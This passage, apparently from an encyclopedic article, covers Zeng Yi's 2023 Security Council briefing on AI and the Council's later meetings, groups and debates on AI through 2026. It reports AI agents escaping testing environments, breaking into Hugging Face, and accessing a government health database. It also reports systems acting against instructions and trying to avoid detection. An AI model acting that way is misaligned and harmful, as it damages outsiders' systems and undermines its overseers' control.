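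- Pérez Loose said the Council could not neglect the challenge of robots in war.

The remaining five said more about the UN as a whole or about using AI. Nicolas de Rivière of France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework", and Lilly Stella Ngyema Ndong of Gabon wanted it to develop regulations with proper control mechanisms. Gonçalves wanted advanced countries to share their knowledge. Takei Shunsuke of Japan thought AI could make the Council more efficient. Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates wanted common rules "before it is too late", but not rigid ones that would hold back emerging countries.

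Members also raised existing disputes. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological development. In the Chinese text of the record (UN Security Council, 2023), he also criticised "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's phrase for its controls on sensitive technology, which makes it clearer that he meant the United States. DeLaurentis spoke next and said that no UN member should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". He probably had China in mind, among others, though he named no country. De Rivière raised the disinformation accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine, and Polyanskiy accused American intelligence services of interfering with technology companies. After these exchanges, Zeng's idea that experts would agree more easily looks reasonable, although governments would presumably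 have chosen the experts.

### What members took from Zeng

Many members shared Zeng's view that people must control weapons. Malta wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, Ecuador wanted one wherever people could not keep sufficient control, and Switzerland supported a mix of prohibitions and restrictions. The United States asked countries to endorse its political declaration, which would make military AI accountable to a human chain of command but would not ban such weapons. Little of this agreement was due to Zeng. França Danese, for instance, quoted a principle on human responsibility that states had approved in 2019.

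Brazil and Ecuador shared Guterres and Zeng's concern about AI and nuclear weapons. None of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, said that people should keep control of these weapons.

No other speaker repeated Zeng's warning about AI in diplomacy. Takei welcomed the UN's efforts to use AI in mediation, and Agyeman praised its use in Libya to find out how people reacted to policies. Both views are compatible with Zeng's, since he objected to machines conducting negotiations, not to negotiators using them for research. Agyeman also linked the project to Libya's better ranking in the 2022 Global Peace Index, but rankings can improve for many other reasons.

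Only Baeriswyl quoted Zeng. She used his line that AI should "never, ever pretend to be human" to support the broader point that AI must be human-centred, with clear responsibility for governments, companies and individuals. She had opened her speech by quoting Ameca, a humanoid robot that had told a journalist "I believe it is only a matter of time" before thousands of robots like it were making a difference. Ameca's "I believe" is very close to the "I think" that Zeng had just called misleading.

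No member responded to his proposal for a working group. Switzerland's monitoring or China's studies would have given such a group substantial work, but neither delegation linked its idea to the proposal.

### Zeng and the Chinese government

Zeng and Zhang both wanted AI to serve good purposes under human control, with a central role for the UN and participation by every country. Zeng's phrase "a shared future for all" resembles the "community of a shared future for humankind" that Zhang promoted as Chinese policy. After the meeting, Zeng added that the five permanent members should lead and set an example, according to comments that Village Voice News reposted from Global Times.

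Zhang was more specific than Zeng about loss of control. He asked for warning systems, testing throughout an AI system's life and assurance that "risks beyond human control do not occur". His "pause button" is a stop button in the Chinese text and in the English version in AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), from a collection of AI policy documents. Zhang was asking for the ability to stop a system in an emergency, whereas "pause" could suggest that China was echoing the open letter calling for a pause, which Zeng had signed. Zhang also said that China would continue to "prioritize development".

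Zeng and Zhang differed most on extinction. Zhang never mentioned extinction or superintelligence, and he singled out misuse of AI, particularly by terrorists and extremists, as the threat to peace. Unlike Zeng, he also defended each country's right to govern AI according to its national conditions and complained about technological hegemony. Zeng asked for human control of all AI-enabled weapons and of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zhang opposed autonomous killing by machines but otherwise asked countries for a "responsible defence policy", which leaves them much more freedom. China's statement is good evidence that its government took loss of control seriously in 2023, but it does not show that the government shared Zeng's view of extinction.

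### Press coverage

The main news agencies left out Zeng's extinction warning. The Associated Press story on ClickOrlando led with Clark and reported Zeng's working group and his call for human control of weapons. Reuters' *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* led with Zhang and the American warning about repression. The longer version in Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* named Zeng as a briefer but did not quote him. *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023), from China's state news agency Xinhua, did not mention him, though it quoted Guterres on existential risks.

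Some other outlets covered Zeng briefly. VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quoted him on AI pretending to be human, and China Daily (2023) reported his call for a UN framework. The UN's video package for broadcasters, UNifeed's *UN / ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE PEACE AND SECURITY* (2023), had no clip of Zeng or Clark. Reporters may have thought the ambassadors were more newsworthy, or that the extinction warning was too familiar after the May statement.

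The warning still appeared in the opening summary of the UN press release and in the text that Global Times published under Zeng's name. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research group, also mentioned it in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (2023), where he summarised Zeng as wanting near-term and long-term strategies against extinction from superintelligence. This summary merges Zeng's near-term and long-term arguments.

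## What the Council did afterwards

In July 2023, Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security to study both near-term and long-term problems. He thought experts could work together flexibly and scientifically, agree more easily on technical questions, and then help members make decisions. By December 2026 the Council had not created such a formal body. A new informal Council expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report of 24 November.

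### Formal and informal groups

A formal working group would be a subsidiary body, which the Council creates by its own decision. Such a body has a mandate and a chair, and all fifteen members normally sit on it. These bodies usually work by consensus, so one unwilling member can delay their work. Interested members can start an informal expert group without a Council decision, and the rest can stay away, but the group can't decide anything for the Council. Some members set one up on climate and security in 2020, although others, including Russia, doubted that the subject belonged in the Council.

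The "experts" in such groups are mostly diplomats who follow the subject for their countries' missions, and outside specialists attend as guests. Zeng expected his group to agree because its members would argue from science, but diplomats with instructions from their capitals would bring their governments' disagreements with them. If the new group follows the usual pattern, it is much weaker than what Zeng asked for, and it covers technology in general. It could still give the Council regular discussion of the subject between major debates.

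Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), published eight months earlier, was probably the more immediate model for the group. It recommended an "Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security", almost exactly the group that met in November. It also recommended a separate working group for coordination, analysis and information-sharing, open to more than governments, which seems closer to Zeng's idea.

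### Three years of meetings

Between Zeng's briefing and December 2026, the Council or some of its members returned to AI or to new technology more broadly at least eight times.

| Date | Format and organiser | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting, Albania and the United Arab Emirates | AI, hate speech and disinformation |
| 21 October 2024 | Briefing, Switzerland | Scientific developments and peace |
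| 19 December 2024 | Briefing, United States | AI |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting, Greece and France | Safe and inclusive AI for peace |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate, South Korea | AI and international peace and security |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal interactive dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing, France | AI and international security |
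| 24 November 2026 | Open debate, Latvia | Resolving conflicts during rapid technological change |

The early meetings mostly concerned problems that members had already discussed in July 2023, such as disinformation.

Switzerland's meeting in October 2024 produced a presidential statement, S/PRST/2024/6, which Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies* describes as a Swiss-authored statement on science, technology and innovation. All fifteen members had to accept it, so the permanent members could still agree on a text about technology if it was general enough. The official record, the United Nations' *Anticipating the impact of scientific developments on international peace and security*, lists the briefers as Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute; Amin Awad, from a Geneva centre on the governance of armed forces and police; and Jocelyne Bloch and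 Grégoire Courtine, two life scientists from Lausanne.

The United States held a signature event on AI during its Council presidency that December. The United Nations' *Ministerial-level briefing on artificial intelligence (AI)* lists Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, as the expected chair. The briefers were Guterres, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. LeCun has long dismissed warnings, like the one Zeng gave the Council, that AI could wipe out humanity.

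Loss of control became a prominent subject in September 2025, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired an open debate, a format in which countries outside the Council can also speak. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, told the Council that some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He said companies were starting to use AI in AI research, which might speed this up, and scientists still didn't know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. If AI's abilities kept growing before scientists solved that problem, it might operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to the transcript of his remarks in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. He said this would put all of humanity at risk, and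 he thought governments should plan for it even if it was unlikely.

Bengio's case is easier to assess than Zeng's. He gave a rough date and explained why AI might become so capable. His conclusion also doesn't depend on the danger being likely, since governments prepare for many disasters they don't expect. But he didn't explain what an uncontrolled AI would do to people, or why, so the last step of the argument, from loss of control to extinction, was as poorly supported as it had been in 2023. He also named two other dangers, deliberate misuse and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

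In the same debate, Guterres again asked for human control over every use of force. The third briefer, Yejin Choi of Stanford, worried that only a few companies in a few countries could afford to build the best models, and she wanted research into smaller systems that learn from much less data. She said little about catastrophe. Members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

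Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece initiated a further statement, dated 31 December 2025. It recalls the Council's responsibility for peace and security and promises continued attention to AI's implications for that work. It also says that uses of AI must comply with international law, including the laws of war and human rights law. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement takes no direct position on AI governance, and welcomes this vagueness because interested members can monitor AI without first settling who has jurisdiction. That reading is reasonable, but the statement leaves monitoring voluntary, as it already was when Switzerland and Malta asked for it in 2023.

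On 2 September 2026, Council members held an informal interactive dialogue, a private format with no official record, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict. Zeng had devoted the first part of his briefing to AI for peace, which governments have found easier to discuss than the dangers of AI.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the presidency that month and called a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, calls it the Council's first meeting focused specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The 2023 meeting had covered topics ranging from mine clearance to disinformation.

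Members now had actual incidents to discuss. In July 2026 a large group of autonomous agents built by OpenAI had escaped their testing environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel on AI published an account of this just as the General Assembly's new session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In July 2023 he had attributed the warnings of existential risk to AI's developers.

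These incidents are much better evidence of loss of control than anything Zeng could cite in 2023. They show that agents can act outside the limits their developers set and harm outsiders. They still fall far short of extinction, or of the irreversible loss of control that Bengio had described. The agents also exploited weaknesses in computer systems, not the human weaknesses Zeng had warned about.

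France gave its own reason for involving the Council, saying that AI makes it easier to acquire expertise in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. This connects AI to weapons of mass destruction and terrorism, which the Council has dealt with for decades. A government can accept this argument even if it considers superintelligence unrealistic.

Four people from outside governments briefed the Council:

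- Bengio, by now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, said that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats.
- Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.
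- Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned of misuse, including for biological weapons, and of AI advancing beyond its developers' ability to control it.
- Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought the biggest risk was an unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

Amodei came closest to Zeng's warning. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. That condition makes his claim more cautious than Zeng's, but he was describing technology his own company was building. Altman's standard was demanding, given that his company's agents had escaped from their tests two months earlier.

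Delangue disagreed with the tone of such warnings. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he said that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten the public and shouldn't drive decisions. Zeng had also objected to treating AI as human, but he saw no conflict between that and warning about extinction. Delangue proposed more open-source AI, which would help defenders who can't afford the leading companies' products. This would also benefit his company, and it is hard to reconcile with France's concern, because people who want to build weapons could download the models too.

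The four were much closer on incident reporting. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for warning governments. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of their agents' actions. A Council working group could have worked out the details of such a scheme without first reaching agreement on the risk of extinction.

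Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Bengio had made a similar point about verification in 2025, comparing it to nuclear arms control. Without verification, a country that kept an agreement would have to trust that its rivals were keeping it too.

The United States and China took opposite positions on who should govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). American policy had changed since 2023, when the US delegate welcomed further Council discussion of how to act against misuse, and since Blinken's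 event the following year. China's position was more consistent with what its ambassador had said in 2023. But a government risks little by supporting shared governance when its main rival is certain to refuse it, so the speech is weak evidence of which limits China would accept.

Kratsios didn't reject all cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents the same week. The two governments could apparently work together on a problem the Council's briefers also considered urgent, even though they disagreed about what the UN should do. Xinhua reported the briefers' proposals but no decision by the Council.

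The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot may not have taken part. Before the meeting, Zhang (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that both were expected to brief, but Xinhua's account of the speeches mentions neither. In 2023 the Council did hear from one Chinese scientist, alongside one American company.

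Two months later, the Council's discussion returned to the use of AI in war. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired the November debate (Valsts prezidenta kanceleja, *Valsts prezidents vada ANO Drošības padomes augsta līmeņa atklātās debates*, 2026). UN News introduced the debate by citing AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation, and Guterres told members they had "a special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising peace.

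### Why there was no formal body

Security Council Report's study attributes the lack of progress to divisions among states, "particularly the permanent members", which have prevented a shared approach and made it harder to agree on formal texts. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in September 2026, similarly concludes that a dedicated subsidiary body or a new agenda item would need more consensus among the permanent members than existed.

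The obstacle is more political than legal. In 1945 the powers that sponsored the UN Charter listed the creation of subsidiary bodies among procedural matters, on which the veto doesn't apply. The Council used this rule in 1959 to send a subcommittee to Laos despite a Soviet vote against it, but this was exceptional, and the Soviet Union disputed it. A working group on AI would be of limited use if the United States or Russia refused to join, since neither would feel obliged to consider its advice.

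Permanent members have an obvious reason to resist rules on military AI, since they are developing it. Their resistance to a group that only gives advice is harder to explain. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests one reason, which is that a standing body produces reports with recommendations, and governments then have to explain why they are ignoring them. Another possible reason is Russia's complaint in 2023 that other forums already covered the subject.

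Council members disagreed over language about technology even in a statement on terrorism, a subject on which they usually agree more easily. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported on 11 September 2026 that members were due to adopt the presidential statement that day, their first on terrorism in five years. The talks had reportedly been tense over its new language on technology and its references to particular groups.

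The New York University report therefore recommends adapting what the Council already has. Members could hold recurring briefings on AI, include AI risks in their work on particular countries, and ask existing sanctions experts to look for violations that involve AI. According to the report, using AI in the Council's own prevention and peacekeeping work would probably meet the least resistance. That seems right politically, but using AI this way would do almost nothing about loss of control, since a better tool for monitoring ceasefires doesn't make AI agents safer.

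The report also raises the harder legal question of when AI would qualify as a threat to peace, which nobody has properly worked out. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council must decide that such a threat exists before sanctions or force can follow. If a company's agent breaks into another country's government database without anyone telling it to, it is unclear which state, if any, the Council should hold responsible. An expert group could usefully study this before a more serious case arrives.

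### The case for the General Assembly

Some governments have a principled reason for keeping AI out of the Council and in the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a seat and none has a veto. Most AI is civilian, as Brazil pointed out in 2023, and treating it as a security matter gives the most say to the Council's five permanent members, which want to keep their own military advantages. There was also plenty of interest in AI outside the Council. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

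The Assembly has also done more than the Council to create new institutions. Guterres set up his advisory body in October 2023, with Zeng among its 39 members. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The Assembly established both in August 2025, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets every year. The panel most resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of three models for a new UN entity that Guterres had named to the Council in 2023. By December 2026 the UN had not created anything like another of those models, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can carry out inspections.

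The Assembly dealt with military AI separately, adopting resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security in December 2024. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Guterres then published the first report by a Secretary-General on the subject, and the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. The first took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June and included nongovernmental organisations, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). These three days of informal discussion were a modest start on the dedicated process, open to all states, that Guterres had recommended.

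The Assembly is weak because it mostly can't bind anyone. Its panel can describe an escaped AI agent in detail, but it can't order a company or a government to act. Security Council Report wants the two organs to complement each other, with the Council drawing on work done elsewhere and concentrating on threats to peace. It argues that the Council can't simply wait, because the dangers of a new technology may become fully visible only once it is widely used and harder to contain. This is a good answer to the claim that the Assembly should handle AI alone, but it doesn't show that the Council needs a new body.

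The two organs worked together to some extent in September 2026, when the co-chair of the Assembly's panel briefed the Council days after the panel had published its account of the Hugging Face attack. But he did so because France invited him. The New York University report criticizes the Council for having no systematic way to use the Assembly's new sources of expertise.

### The missed target on autonomous weapons

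In September 2025 Guterres repeated to the Council his 2023 call for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one member can block a treaty that a large majority supports.

The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with delegates from more than 120 countries. In a video message, Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'*, 2026). About 100 countries pushed for such negotiations but failed to get them. On 24 November, five weeks before his deadline, Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our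 future" and called for urgent negotiations (Deeb, *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, 2026).
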